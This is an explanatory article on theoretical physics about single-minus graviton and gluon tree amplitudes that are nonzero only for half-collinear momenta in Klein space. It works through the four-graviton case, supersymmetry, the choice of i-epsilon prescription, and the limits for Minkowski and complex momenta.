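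The last step of the supersymmetry argument now divides by zero. The identity relating the single-minus amplitude to the one with gravitinos on legs 1 and n still holds, but λ₁ and λ_n are proportional, so any λ_q that removes the gravitino term also removes the single-minus term. In the frame with λ₁ = λ_n, the identity only requires the two amplitudes to have the same size. Brandhuber and colleagues extended the gluon amplitudes to a supersymmetric theory and found that, in this frame, every amplitude related to the single-minus one by supersymmetry has the same value.

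The argument from currents works only if the current is finite, but the current is infinite for half-collinear momenta. The individual Feynman diagrams are singular too, because each internal line carries a sum of external momenta, and every such sum squares to zero. All the possible internal momenta, three for four gravitons and ten for five, are therefore on shell at once. Each propagator is then 1/(iε), which has no finite limit as ε goes to zero.

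A further proof uses BCFW recursion. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) explains for gluons that every term in the recursion for a single-minus amplitude contains either a smaller amplitude that already vanishes or a three-particle amplitude with a forbidden combination of helicities. The recursion relies on internal propagators having poles at isolated values of the shift parameter w. But a BCFW shift adds a multiple of one particle's spinor to another's, so if all the λ's start proportional, they stay proportional. Every internal momentum then squares to zero for all w. Brandhuber and colleagues point out that this leaves no isolated poles, so the recursion cannot be derived.

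None of this proves that the amplitude is nonzero. An amplitude can vanish even where the usual proof that it vanishes fails, and the gluon paper contains examples. Physicists split gluon amplitudes into parts, one for each cyclic order of the gluons. For four gluons in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the part that multiplies the δ-functions is

½(sg[23] sg[41] + sg[12] sg[34]),

where sg is the sign, +1 or −1. For the four arrows above this gives 1. For the order 1, 2, 4, 3 we exchange labels 3 and 4, and the two terms cancel. The momenta are the same and the proofs break in the same way, but this part is zero. To find out whether the graviton amplitude is nonzero, one has to keep the iε and do the calculation.

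### Why every angle bracket has to vanish

Before doing that calculation, we can work out where the amplitude could be nonzero. Guevara and colleagues state in the gluon paper that, by induction, it can be nonzero only if all the angle brackets vanish. They do not write out the induction, but their recursion and Miller's formula for the current contain what is needed for it.

If only some of the plus gravitons share a value of z, we can group them into blocks with equal z. The momenta within a block add up to a null momentum, so the rest of the diagram depends on the block as if it were a single massless particle whose arrow is the sum of the block's arrows. Miller derives this merging explicitly. When ⟨ij⟩ goes to zero, the singular part of the current is proportional to a smaller current in which one graviton with spinor λ̃_i + λ̃_j replaces i and j.

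This leaves a single-minus amplitude with one plus leg for each block. If there are at least two blocks, the only remaining denominators are angle brackets between different blocks, which are nonzero. The current is therefore finite, and multiplying it by p_n² = 0 gives zero, as for generic momenta. So for the amplitude to be nonzero, all the plus gravitons must be in one block. Momentum conservation then makes p_n equal to minus the block's total momentum, so λ_n is also proportional to the common λ, and every angle bracket vanishes.

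The supersymmetric identity ⟨na⟩M = 0 also implies that M can be nonzero only when the momenta are half-collinear. If we allow M to contain δ-functions, the equation x f(x) = 0 has nonzero solutions, all of them multiples of δ(x). The derivative δ′(x) is not a solution, because x δ′(x) = −δ(x). So if the identity holds with the iε included, M contains one δ(⟨an⟩) for each plus graviton a, and no derivatives of it.

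### The general form of the amplitude

The amplitude therefore has n − 1 δ-functions that make the momenta half-collinear and two more that impose Σλ̃_i = 0, for a total of n + 1. An ordinary amplitude has four, so single-minus amplitudes have n − 3 extra, matching the n − 3 missing dimensions found above.

The extra δ-functions come from the propagators. A tree diagram with n external legs and only cubic vertices has n − 3 internal lines. With the iε prescription, each propagator contains a δ-function of its squared momentum. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) works this out for four gluons. In the diagram where gluons 3 and 4 meet, the propagator's δ-function sets ⟨34⟩ = 0. Momentum conservation then forces ⟨14⟩ and ⟨24⟩ to vanish, by the same argument as for three particles.

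Guevara and colleagues write the full amplitude ℳₙ in the graviton paper as

ℳₙ = i²⁻ⁿ · ⟨rn⟩ⁿ⁺³ / (⟨r1⟩³⟨r2⟩³ ⋯ ⟨r n−1⟩³) · M₁…ₙ · ∏ δ(⟨an⟩) · δ²(Σ⟨ri⟩λ̃_i).

The product runs over the plus gravitons a = 1, …, n − 1, and the sum runs over all n particles. The reference spinor λ_r is not proportional to λ. The stripped amplitude M₁…ₙ contains everything that this general form does not determine.

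The powers in the prefactor follow from helicity. If we multiply one particle's λ by a positive number t and divide its λ̃ by t, the amplitude must gain a factor of t⁻⁴ for a plus graviton and t⁴ for a minus graviton. For a plus graviton a, the δ-function δ(⟨an⟩) contributes t⁻¹, so the prefactor must contribute t⁻³. The minus graviton appears in all n − 1 collinear δ-functions, which contribute t¹⁻ⁿ, so the prefactor must contribute tⁿ⁺³. The combination ⟨ri⟩λ̃_i does not change. Negative values of t need more care, because the δ-functions scale with powers of |t|, while odd powers of t change sign. In their supersymmetric formula for gluons, Brandhuber and colleagues handle this by putting absolute values into the factor that contains the collinear δ-functions.

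The amplitude must not depend on λ_r. Adding a multiple of λ to λ_r has no effect, since ⟨λi⟩ = 0 for every particle. Multiplying λ_r by a number c changes the prefactor by c⁶⁻²ⁿ and the last δ-function by c⁻², so M has to change by c²ⁿ⁻⁴. It does so if each of its terms is a product of n − 2 square brackets and each bracket comes with its own pair of reference factors, as ⟨ri⟩⟨rj⟩[ij]. (A footnote in the graviton paper gives the power as n − 1, which agrees with 2n − 4 only for n = 3.)

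In the frame λ_i = (1, z_i), with λ_r = (0, 1), every ⟨ri⟩ equals one and the formula reduces to

ℳₙ = i²⁻ⁿ · M₁…ₙ · ∏ δ(z_a − z_n) · δ²(Σλ̃_i).

### What the stripped amplitude can depend on

In this frame M depends only on the λ̃_i, and Lorentz invariance allows them to enter only through the square brackets. If we multiply every λ̃_i by s, each diagram's contribution scales as s²ⁿ⁻² before we include the δ-functions for momentum conservation. Comparing the powers of s in the δ-functions on both sides shows that M must scale as s²ⁿ⁻⁴. Each square bracket scales as s², so M again scales like a product of n − 2 brackets.

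M is also symmetric under any permutation of the n particles, including those that exchange the minus graviton with a plus one. Only the prefactor depends on which graviton is minus, and in the chosen frame the prefactor is one. The collinear δ-functions are the same for leg n as for the other legs, because they only make all the z's equal. MHV amplitudes are similarly symmetric in all the particles once they are divided by the eighth power of the angle bracket of the two minus gravitons. Guevara and colleagues note that the symmetry of M is hard to see in the formula that their recursion produces.

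For three gravitons these properties determine M up to a constant. The arrows form a triangle, and Σλ̃_i = 0 gives [12] = [23] = [31], so there is only one independent bracket. M must scale like one power of it. Exchanging gravitons 1 and 2 changes the sign of [12] but must leave M unchanged, so M is a multiple of the absolute value. The three-graviton amplitude found earlier fixes the constant:

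M₁₂₃ = |[12]|,

which is twice the area of the triangle. Four arrows have three independent square brackets, and then scaling and symmetry leave many possibilities. The sum of the squares of all six brackets would satisfy both conditions, and so would zero.

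## The four-graviton amplitude worked through

Four is the smallest number of gravitons for which the single-minus amplitude vanishes for generic momenta. The four-graviton amplitude has only three Feynman diagrams, so we can add them by hand and see how the sum is zero for generic momenta but nonzero for half-collinear ones.

### Three diagrams

In the graviton paper, Guevara and colleagues start from a recursion for the current F_S of a set S of plus gravitons:

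F_S = 1/(P_S² + iε) · Σ [A,B]² F_A F_B.

P_S is the total momentum of the set S. The sum runs over all ways to split S into two non-empty sets A and B, and [A,B] is the square bracket of their summed arrows. A single graviton has F = 1. F is the current from Miller's argument without the polarization factors and powers of κ.

For gravitons 2 and 3 the recursion gives F₂₃ = [23]²/(p₂₃² + iε), where p₂₃ = p₂ + p₃. Three gravitons can split in three ways, one for each pair that merges first. F₁₂₃ is therefore 1/(p₄² + iε) times the sum of

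- [1,2+3]² [23]² / (p₂₃² + iε),
- [2,1+3]² [13]² / (p₁₃² + iε),
- [3,1+2]² [12]² / (p₁₂² + iε).

We get the amplitude by multiplying F₁₂₃ by −ip₄² and by the δ-functions for momentum conservation, then putting leg 4 on shell. The factor p₄² cancels the outer propagator, and only the three terms in the list remain.

Momentum conservation simplifies the numerators. The four arrows λ̃_i sum to zero, so λ̃₂ + λ̃₃ = −λ̃₁ − λ̃₄ and [1,2+3] = −[14]. Similarly, [2,1+3] = −[24] and [3,1+2] = −[34]. The numerators are then ([14][23])², ([13][24])² and ([12][34])², one for each way of dividing four gravitons into two pairs.

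### One variable for the distance from half-collinear momenta

The other half of momentum conservation is Σz_iλ̃_i = 0. Since the arrows add up to zero, we can subtract z₄ from every z_i, which leaves

(z₁ − z₄)λ̃₁ + (z₂ − z₄)λ̃₂ + (z₃ − z₄)λ̃₃ = 0.

These are two equations for three differences, so for given arrows one free number remains. Any three vectors in a plane satisfy [23]λ̃₁ − [13]λ̃₂ + [12]λ̃₃ = 0, and the differences must be proportional to these coefficients:

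z₁ − z₄ = −t[23],  z₂ − z₄ = t[13],  z₃ − z₄ = −t[12].

The variable t measures how far the momenta are from being half-collinear. At t = 0 all four z's are equal. Subtracting these equations from each other gives the angle brackets among the plus gravitons:

⟨12⟩ = −t([13] + [23]),  ⟨23⟩ = t([12] + [13]),  ⟨13⟩ = t([12] − [23]).

By momentum conservation, the combinations in parentheses are [34], −[14] and [24]. Multiplying each angle bracket by the matching square bracket gives p_ij² = tR_ij, with

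R₁₂ = −[12][34],  R₁₃ = [13][24],  R₂₃ = −[14][23].

The numerators are the squares of the same three numbers, so each diagram has the form

R² / (tR + iε).

For t ≠ 0 we can drop the iε, and the diagram equals R/t, where R is the residue of its pole at t = 0. The gravitons are massless, so p₁₂² + p₁₃² + p₂₃² = p₄² = 0, and the three residues therefore sum to zero. The amplitude then vanishes for every t ≠ 0, as the older arguments imply.

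### What happens at t = 0

Now keep the iε. Applying the formula for 1/(x + iε) with x = tR, and using δ(tR) = δ(t)/|R|, we get

R² / (tR + iε) = R · PV(1/t) − (i/2) |R| δ(t).

The principal-value parts still cancel in the sum, because their coefficients are the residues. The δ-functions have the absolute values of the residues as coefficients, and these cannot cancel. The three diagrams add up to

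−(i/2) (|R₁₂| + |R₁₃| + |R₂₃|) δ(t).

The spikes all have the same sign because every diagram has a negative imaginary part. The imaginary part of 1/(p² + iε) is negative whatever the sign of p², and each numerator is a square. The result depends on Feynman's prescription because with principal-value propagators, the sum would be zero at t = 0 too.

It remains to turn δ(t) into the δ-functions of the general formula. The momentum-conserving δ-functions fix z₁ − z₄ and z₂ − z₄ in terms of z₃ − z₄, and contribute a factor 1/|[12]|. Since z₃ − z₄ = −t[12], we also have δ(t) = |[12]| δ(z₃ − z₄). The factors of |[12]| cancel and leave exactly δ(z₁ − z₄)δ(z₂ − z₄)δ(z₃ − z₄). The constants combine to (−i)(−i/2) = −½, while the general formula has i²⁻⁴ = −1 in front of the stripped amplitude. Hence

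M₁₂₃₄ = ½ ( |[12][34]| + |[13][24]| + |[14][23]| ),

which is the four-graviton amplitude in the graviton paper.

Since the three residues add up to zero, the one with the largest absolute value cancels the other two, so half the sum of the absolute values equals the largest absolute value. M₁₂₃₄ therefore vanishes only if all three products vanish. If every graviton has nonzero energy, this requires all four arrows to lie along one line, which is the ordinary collinear case. For all other half-collinear momenta, the amplitude is nonzero.

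### One graviton in, three out

Take ω = (1, 1, 1, −3) and z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2). Both the ω_i and the products ω_i z̃_i add up to zero, so momentum is conserved. The minus graviton, leg 4, is ingoing and the other three are outgoing. The square brackets are

[12] = −1, [13] = −5, [23] = −4, [14] = 6, [24] = 3, [34] = −9.

The diagrams then contribute as follows.

| Pair that merges first | p² of the pair | Value for t ≠ 0 | Spike at t = 0 |
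|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −9t | −9/t | −(i/2) · 9 δ(t) |
| 1 and 3 | −15t | −15/t | −(i/2) · 15 δ(t) |
| 2 and 3 | 24t | 24/t | −(i/2) · 24 δ(t) |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | −24i δ(t) |

So M₁₂₃₄ = 24, which is also what the product formula for decays gives.

The spike is already visible when ε is small but finite, such as 0.001. At t = 1 the diagrams are close to −9, −15 and 24, and their sum is about −0.003i. At t = 0 each diagram equals −iR²/ε, and the sum is −882,000i. As ε shrinks, the sum at t = 1 goes to zero and the spike grows taller, but the area under it stays at −48πi. If δ(t) is normalized to have area 2π, the sum therefore tends to −24i δ(t).

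The arrows used earlier to illustrate half-collinear momenta, (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−3, −4), give products of size 5, 3 and 8, so their amplitude is 8.

### Two in, two out

The derivation made no assumption about which gravitons are ingoing. For ω = (1, 1, −1, −1) and z̃ = (0, 3, 1, 2), gravitons 1 and 2 are outgoing and gravitons 3 and 4 are ingoing. The brackets are

[12] = −3, [13] = 1, [23] = −2, [14] = 2, [24] = −1, [34] = −1.

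The residues are R₁₂ = −3, R₁₃ = −1 and R₂₃ = 4. They again add up to zero, and half the sum of their absolute values is M₁₂₃₄ = 4.

Klein space does not separate ingoing from outgoing particles, so "two in, two out" holds only in this frame. The arrows here are (1, 0), (1, 3), (−1, −1) and (−1, −2). A Lorentz transformation that takes each arrow (a, b) to (−a + 2b, −b) changes the ω's to (−1, 5, −1, −3), so graviton 2 is now outgoing and the other three are ingoing. The transformation leaves every square bracket unchanged, and the amplitude is still 4.

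### Symmetry in all four gravitons

The result is symmetric in all four gravitons, even though graviton 4 had a special role in the derivation as the minus graviton and the leg that started off shell. Relabelling the gravitons only permutes the three pairings, and the absolute values remove any sign from reversing a bracket. For example, exchanging gravitons 1 and 4 swaps the first and second terms and leaves the third unchanged.

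Outside the special frame, each bracket again has its two reference factors. Every graviton appears once in every term, so the amplitude is multiplied by |⟨r1⟩⟨r2⟩⟨r3⟩⟨r4⟩|. Brandhuber and colleagues use an equivalent form in their supergravity amplitude.

They also remark that general properties, such as helicity scaling and permutation symmetry, fix the four-graviton expression up to an overall factor. This seems too strong, given the earlier counterexample, the sum of the squares of all six brackets. The remark holds if we also require each term to be a product of two absolute brackets in which every graviton appears once. Then only the three pairings are possible, and symmetry gives them equal coefficients. We know the amplitude has this form from the calculation, which also gives the factor of one half.

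### Why some gluon amplitudes cancel

The same calculation for gluons explains why one of their ordered amplitudes was zero in the earlier example. For the order 1, 2, 3, 4, only neighbouring gluons can merge, so the diagram in which 1 and 3 merge first is absent. The brackets in the gluon recursion are also not squared. The two remaining diagrams are

R₂₃/(tR₂₃ + iε) − R₁₂/(tR₁₂ + iε).

For t ≠ 0 they are 1/t and −1/t, which cancel. At t = 0 they leave −(i/2)(sg R₂₃ − sg R₁₂)δ(t), where sg means the sign. This reproduces the four-gluon formula in the gluon paper, which derives such results from a general identity for products of propagators.

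The signs can cancel, unlike the absolute values in gravity. In the example with residues −9, −15 and 24, the amplitude for the order 1, 2, 3, 4 is 1 because it involves −9 and 24, which have opposite signs. The amplitude for the order 1, 2, 4, 3 is zero because it involves −9 and −15, which have the same sign. The graviton amplitude for the same momenta is 24.

### The same amplitude from three trees

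Guevara and colleagues obtained the four-graviton result from their general recursion and did not present the calculation in terms of t. The result first appears as a sum over three Cayley trees, the three ways of joining gravitons 1, 2 and 3 with two lines. OpenAI (2026) published a transcript of GPT-5.2 Pro's work on the problem, which contains this sum written out with sign functions.

Each tree contributes the product of the absolute values of the brackets on its two lines, multiplied by the average of two signs, one for each line. Removing a line splits the tree into two parts, A and B. The line's sign is + if [A,B] has the same sign as the bracket on that line, written with its endpoint in A first, and − otherwise.

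For the decay example, the tree 1–2–3 has lines with brackets −1 and −4. Removing the first line gives [1,2+3] = −6, and removing the second gives [1+2,3] = −9. Both signs are +, so the tree contributes 4. The tree 1–3–2 contributes 20, and the tree 2–1–3 contributes zero because its two signs differ. The total is again 24. In the second example the trees contribute 6, −2 and 0, for a total of 4, so a single tree's contribution can be negative even though the total never is.

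These numbers differ from the diagrams' contributions of 12, 7.5 and 4.5 in the decay example. Miller stresses that for currents, too, individual trees do not correspond to individual Feynman diagrams, and only the sums agree.

Collecting the terms that share a sign takes us from the trees to the compact formula. For instance, the sign of [1,2+3] multiplies both [12]·|[23]| and [13]·|[23]|. Together they give |[12] + [13]|·|[23]|, which is |[14][23]|. The other terms combine in the same way into |[12][34]| and |[13][24]|.

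### A soft graviton

The transcript also tests the tree form by letting the energy of graviton 1 go to zero. The compact formula makes this test short. As λ̃₁ goes to zero, the other three arrows close into a triangle, so |[34]|, |[24]| and |[23]| all approach the three-graviton amplitude M₂₃₄. This gives

M₁₂₃₄ → ½ ( |[12]| + |[13]| + |[14]| ) M₂₃₄,

which is the form that Weinberg's soft theorem takes for half-collinear momenta: the smaller amplitude times a sum of contributions from the soft graviton attaching to each of the others. The sum of the squares of all six brackets fails this test, because it does not go to zero with the energy of graviton 1.

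## What it means for an amplitude to be nonzero only on special momenta

In the decay example, the sum of the diagrams is zero for every value of t except t = 0, where it has a δ-function spike of area −48πi. A δ-function is a distribution, which we define by the results of multiplying it by smooth functions and integrating. A distribution is zero only if all of these integrals are zero. In the decay example, the integral with a smooth function f(t) is −48πi f(0), which is nonzero whenever f(0) is, so the amplitude is nonzero as a distribution. An ordinary function that is nonzero only at one point can be treated as zero for most purposes, because its value at a single point doesn't affect any of its integrals.

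The function f corresponds physically to the wave packets of real particles, which contain a spread of momenta. The amplitude for wave packets to scatter is an integral over that spread. In Klein space, the spike would contribute a finite amount to this integral if the packets overlapped with the half-collinear regime.

### Rational and distributional parts

Brandhuber and colleagues divide tree amplitudes into two parts. The rational part is the ordinary function of the brackets that physicists get when they take generic momenta and drop the iε. The distributional part consists of the δ-functions that appear when they keep the iε. According to Brandhuber and colleagues, all tree amplitudes in Klein space have distributional terms. Single-minus amplitudes are special because their rational part vanishes, leaving only the distributional part.

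The gluon MHV amplitude has both parts. In the frame λ_i = (1, z_i), the Parke–Taylor formula contains a factor 1/(z₁ − z₂) for gluons 1 and 2, and a similar factor for every other pair of neighbours. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues restore the iε, which turns this factor into

1/(z₁ − z₂ + iε sg[12]) = PV(1/(z₁ − z₂)) − (i/2) sg[12] δ(z₁ − z₂).

Multiplying out the factors gives one term with only principal values, which is the rational part, and many terms with δ-functions. With five gluons, for instance, one of these terms is nonzero when ⟨12⟩ = 0 and the other angle brackets are not zero. Physicists usually ignore such terms because the rational part is also present. The numerator of the MHV amplitude is the fourth power of the angle bracket of the two minus gluons, which removes any term that would require all the angle brackets to vanish. So although δ-functions are common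 in Klein space, the MHV amplitude has no term that is nonzero only in the half-collinear regime.

BCFW recursion can't detect the distributional part of any amplitude, because it drops the iε and reconstructs the amplitude from its poles. The distributions 0 and δ(t) are equal for all t ≠ 0, as are PV(1/t) and the limit of 1/(t + iε), so a method that relies on generic momenta gives the same result for both members of each pair. For MHV amplitudes, the recursion therefore gives the correct rational part without the δ-functions, and for single-minus amplitudes it gives zero. Since these results are the same with or without a distributional part, the recursion's long record of correct results is no evidence against one.

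Brandhuber and colleagues found a similar gap in another standard method, which obtains gluon amplitudes from an integral over a space of matrices called a Grassmannian. For single-minus amplitudes, the matrix is a single row of numbers c_i, and the integral forces λ_i = c_iλ, which is the half-collinear condition. The integral produces the right δ-functions and prefactor, but it has no sign functions, so it does not give the stripped amplitude.

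The two parts also explain why recent papers describe the same theory in opposite ways. Self-dual gravity is the part of Einstein's theory built only from the vertex that joins two plus gravitons and one minus graviton, and there is a similar theory for gluons. Miller writes in the abstract of his review that the only non-trivial amplitudes in these theories are the all-plus amplitudes at one loop. Heuveline, Ruzziconi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4*, write that only the single-minus amplitudes are nonzero at tree level. They agree about the calculation. The zero in Miller's table is correct for rational parts, and he notes in his footnote that the amplitudes are distributional.

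Some of Miller's other remarks also assume that the tree amplitudes vanish. For example, he says that a description of self-dual gravity on the boundary of spacetime must go beyond the classical level to have any non-trivial scattering. This no longer follows once the distributional part of the amplitudes is included.

### Supersymmetry permits the amplitude

The supersymmetric Ward identities allow a single-minus amplitude if the momenta are half-collinear. Brandhuber and colleagues wrote down a complete set of supersymmetric amplitudes for N=8 supergravity that includes this amplitude. N=8 supergravity has the largest possible amount of supersymmetry, and its graviton belongs to a family of 256 particle states.

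To handle the whole family at once, they give each particle i eight anticommuting variables η_i^A, with A = 1, …, 8. A term with m of these variables describes particle i with helicity 2 − m/2. A plus graviton has m = 0, a plus gravitino has m = 1, and a minus graviton has m = 8. The amplitudes for all members of the family then fit into one expression:

i²⁻ⁿ · Δ · M̃₁…ₙ / (⟨r1⟩² ⋯ ⟨rn⟩²) · δ²(Σ⟨ri⟩λ̃_i) · δ⁸(Σ⟨ri⟩η_i).

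Here Δ contains the n − 1 collinear δ-functions, and M̃ is the stripped graviton amplitude, written in a form valid in any frame.

For an anticommuting variable, δ(η) is η, so the last factor is a product of eight sums, Σ⟨ri⟩η_i^A, one for each A. Each way of taking one η from every sum gives an amplitude. Taking η_n from all eight sums gives the amplitude with a minus graviton on leg n. Taking η₁ from one sum and η_n from the other seven gives the gravitino amplitude in the Ward identity, with a plus gravitino on leg 1, a minus gravitino on leg n, and plus gravitons on the other legs. With four particles there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such choices. In the special frame every ⟨ri⟩ has the same value, so all the resulting amplitudes have the same size.

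Both kinds of supersymmetry give zero when applied to the expression. The first multiplies it by Σλ_iη_i^A. For half-collinear momenta this is proportional to Σ⟨ri⟩η_i^A, which already appears in the product, and the square of an anticommuting quantity is zero. The second replaces one η_i with λ̃_i. This turns one of the eight sums into Σ⟨ri⟩λ̃_i, which is zero by momentum conservation.

The same reasoning shows why single-minus amplitudes vanish for generic momenta. Σλ_iη_i^A has two components for each A because λ_i is a two-component spinor. For generic momenta these components are independent, which gives sixteen conditions, and a term that satisfies them all must contain at least sixteen η's. Each minus graviton supplies eight, so an amplitude needs at least two of them. If all the λ_i are proportional, only eight conditions remain, and one minus graviton is enough.

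This is a consistency check, since Brandhuber and colleagues take the higher stripped amplitudes from Guevara and colleagues. For three particles, their expression agrees with the already known supergravity amplitude. It also means that a common statement about supersymmetry needs the qualifier "for generic momenta". The introduction to *Two-Loop n-Point Identical Helicity Amplitude for Gravity*, for example, still says that supersymmetry forces single-minus amplitudes to vanish to all orders.

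### Cross sections and ordinary spacetime

Half-collinear momenta have measure zero, meaning that allowed momenta picked at random have zero probability of being half-collinear. Brandhuber and colleagues say that the amplitudes do not themselves contribute to cross sections, the collision rates that experiments measure. Measure zero alone does not imply this, because a δ-function is also supported on a set of measure zero and has a nonzero integral.

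In Minkowski space, real momenta can be half-collinear only if they are fully collinear, and there the delta-function spike disappears. For example, in the four-graviton diagram where gravitons 2 and 3 merge first, the numerator is ([14][23])² and the propagator contains δ(p₂₃²). In Minkowski space, |[ij]|² is proportional to |p_ij²|, and momentum conservation gives p₁₄² = p₂₃². The size of the numerator is therefore proportional to (p₂₃²)², which gives zero when multiplied by δ(p₂₃²). In Klein space, p₂₃² can go to zero because ⟨23⟩ does, while [14] and [23] stay fixed, so the numerator doesn't remove the spike.

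Krys raises the same limitation about the gluon result in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*. He wrote a doctoral thesis on gluon amplitudes and used the vanishing of single-minus trees extensively. He accepts that the standard proof has a gap, which he had never thought to look for, but notes that the special momenta do not exist in Minkowski space. Collision calculations that set these trees to zero therefore remain correct.

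OpenAI's announcement, *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons*, says that graviton interactions "long assumed to vanish" can arise under well-defined conditions. This is accurate if those conditions include momenta in Klein space. It doesn't mean that physicists have found a new process that gravitons in our universe could undergo.

Brandhuber and colleagues give two reasons to study the amplitudes anyway. One is that three-particle amplitudes also vanish for real Minkowski momenta, yet BCFW recursion builds all the others from them. An amplitude can therefore be useful without describing a possible experiment, but this doesn't show that the larger single-minus amplitudes are useful, because the recursion works without them.

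Their other reason is that a claim about the symmetries of scattering should cover every part of the amplitudes. They tested this on N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a highly supersymmetric relative of gluon theory. Its tree amplitudes for gluons in a fixed cyclic order have a hidden "dual conformal" symmetry. To see it, one writes each momentum as a difference between neighbouring points, p_i = x_i − x_{i+1}, and replaces each x_i with x_i/x_i². The amplitude should then gain a factor x₁²x₂² ⋯ xₙ². The original proof used BCFW recursion, so it covered only the rational part.

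Brandhuber and colleagues worked out how each factor of the single-minus amplitude changes:

| Factor | What it gains |
|---|---|
| Collinear δ-functions and their prefactor | (x₁²)² x₂² ⋯ xₙ² |
| δ-function for the λ̃'s | (x₁²)³ |
| δ-function for the η's | (x₁²)⁻⁴ |

The product is already x₁²x₂² ⋯ xₙ², so the symmetry holds only if the stripped amplitude doesn't change. This has been shown for any number of gluons.

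The proof requires every x_i² to have the same sign, a restriction that doesn't matter for rational functions. If the signs differ, the replacement can change the sign of p² in a propagator, and with it the effect of the iε. In the four-gluon amplitude, the two terms could then change by different signs. Brandhuber and colleagues avoid this by choosing the origin so that every x_i² is positive, which they can do because the stripped amplitude depends only on differences between the points.

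This is good evidence that the distributional part belongs with the rest of the gluon amplitudes. The evidence doesn't carry over directly to gravity, because the points x_i require a fixed order of the particles and gravitons have none. Brandhuber and colleagues have so far only suggested possible physical roles. For example, the distributional trees might show up in the one-loop amplitudes, which are nonzero for ordinary momenta, but nobody has shown that they do.

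### Complex momenta

According to the abstracts of the gluon and graviton papers, single-minus amplitudes are nonzero in Klein space "or for complexified momenta". Part of this is true by definition, since a real momentum in Klein space is a Minkowski momentum with an imaginary p₂. The harder case is general complex momenta, where Guevara and colleagues say only that they believe the result holds. The brackets are then complex numbers, which have no sign, so the sign functions in the gluon formulas lose their meaning.

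Brandhuber and colleagues seem to give two answers about whether the amplitude vanishes. The argument about meromorphic functions described earlier implies that it does. But in discussing the Grassmannian integral, they also consider complex half-collinear momenta with holomorphic δ-functions and describe a stripped gluon amplitude that need not vanish.

A holomorphic δ-function comes from differentiating 1/z with respect to the complex conjugate of z. The derivative is zero everywhere except at z = 0, where it has a spike. Replacing z with az divides this spike by a, whereas an ordinary δ-function is divided by |a|. According to Brandhuber and colleagues, the ratios that produced sign functions then equal one. The stripped gluon amplitude is a single constant, −1, 0 or 1, throughout the half-collinear regime. They don't say which constant applies for each number of gluons, and they list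 the complex counterpart of the stripped amplitude as an open question.

We can make the same replacement in the earlier graviton calculations. For three gravitons, we divided [12]² by |[12]| to get the amplitude. Dividing by [12] instead gives [12], which is nonzero. For four gravitons, each diagram has the numerator R² and the propagator 1/(tR). The holomorphic δ-function contributes 1/R where the real one contributed 1/|R|, so each diagram's spike is proportional to R. The three R's sum to zero. In the decay example, the sum is −9 − 15 + 24 = 0, whereas the absolute values gave 9 + 15 + 24 = 48. The two diagrams for four gluons in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 also cancel, giving 1 − 1 = 0.

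The simplest continuation to complex momenta makes the four-particle amplitudes vanish, which agrees with the meromorphic argument. Zero is also one of the constants that Brandhuber and colleagues allow. A different continuation might keep the absolute values, but nobody has constructed one. For four or more particles, the result is much better established for real momenta in Klein space than for general complex momenta.

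### The choice of iε

Feynman's prescription, on which the nonzero result depends, adds iε to p² = tR. Whether the pole in t moves up or down therefore depends on the sign of R. Suppose we add iε directly to t instead. Each diagram becomes

R² / (R(t + iε)) = R/(t + iε),

and the three diagrams cancel for every t, including t = 0, as they do with principal-value propagators. With p² − iε, every spike changes sign and the amplitude is again nonzero.

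The physical reason for Feynman's prescription in Minkowski space is that it makes positive-energy particles travel forward in time. This reason doesn't apply in Klein space, where Guevara and colleagues keep the prescription without arguing for it.

Still, a rule that adds iε to an angle bracket is less natural than Feynman's rule or the principal-value rule, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of spinors. Changing the sign of both λ₁ and λ̃₁ leaves the momentum of particle 1 unchanged but reverses the sign of ⟨12⟩. The other two rules depend only on the momentum, so this argument doesn't favor one of them over the other. The title of the graviton paper refers to amplitudes with Feynman's prescription.

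### A check from anti-de Sitter space

Heuveline and colleagues recovered the four-gluon amplitude by a different route, starting in anti-de Sitter space, which has constant negative curvature and a boundary. In this space, physicists can't send particles in from infinitely far away and collect them again as they can in flat space. They instead compute correlators, which relate measurements at different points on the boundary.

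A correlator contains information about scattering in flat space. Each particle has a three-component boundary momentum k_a. Adding i|k_a| as a fourth component gives a four-vector whose square is zero, so it can serve as the momentum of a massless particle. If the boundary momenta sum to zero, the four-vectors also sum to zero when the "total energy" E = Σ|k_a| is zero. E can be zero only for complex momenta, since every |k_a| is positive for real ones. Near E = 0 the correlator can behave like 1/E, and the coefficient of this pole is the flat-space amplitude, up to normalization.

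Heuveline and colleagues computed these correlators for self-dual Yang–Mills theory, the gluon counterpart of self-dual gravity. With four gluons, only the single-minus correlator can have such a pole. Its coefficient is the sum of two terms, one with (p₁ + p₂)² in the denominator and the other with (p₁ + p₄)². By an identity between the polarization vectors, this sum multiplied by a certain factor is zero. The factor is nonzero for generic momenta, so the two terms cancel. When the momenta are half-collinear, the factor is zero and the identity no longer implies that the terms cancel. Both denominators are also zero in this case.

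Adding iε to both denominators gave a definite answer. It was proportional to the four-gluon amplitude in the gluon paper and had the same sign functions, collinear δ-functions and prefactor.

The agreement is a useful check on the numerators and δ-functions, which here come from a calculation in curved space. It is weaker evidence about the iε prescription, because the calculation uses a Euclidean version of anti-de Sitter space and doesn't produce a prescription of its own. Heuveline and colleagues inserted the standard one by hand in the last step. If they had used principal values, the two terms would have cancelled here too. The check is also not fully independent, since Andrew Strominger is an author of this paper as well as the gluon and graviton papers. It covers only gluons, and the four-graviton amplitude has no corresponding check yet because Heuveline and colleagues deferred the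 gravitational calculation.

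## The formula for any number of gravitons

For four gravitons, each diagram had one propagator, and a single number t measured the distance from half-collinear momenta. For n gravitons, each diagram has n − 3 propagators that depend on n − 3 such numbers, and all the propagators become infinite when the momenta are half-collinear. Replacing each propagator with its δ-function term no longer works, because sums of products of principal values that cancel for generic momenta can leave additional δ-functions. Guevara and colleagues therefore rearrange the diagrams into a different kind of tree before making the momenta half-collinear.

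### Currents and Cayley trees

They start from the Berends–Giele recursion used above for four gravitons,

F_S = 1/(P_S² + iε) · Σ [A,B]² F_A F_B,

which builds the current of a set S from the currents of its two parts. For generic momenta, this is already an efficient algorithm. Seven gravitons have 945 cubic diagrams, but the six plus gravitons have only 63 non-empty subsets, and a program can compute the current of each subset once and store it. For half-collinear momenta, the currents contain δ-functions, so a program can't store them as numbers. We first need a formula that solves the recursion.

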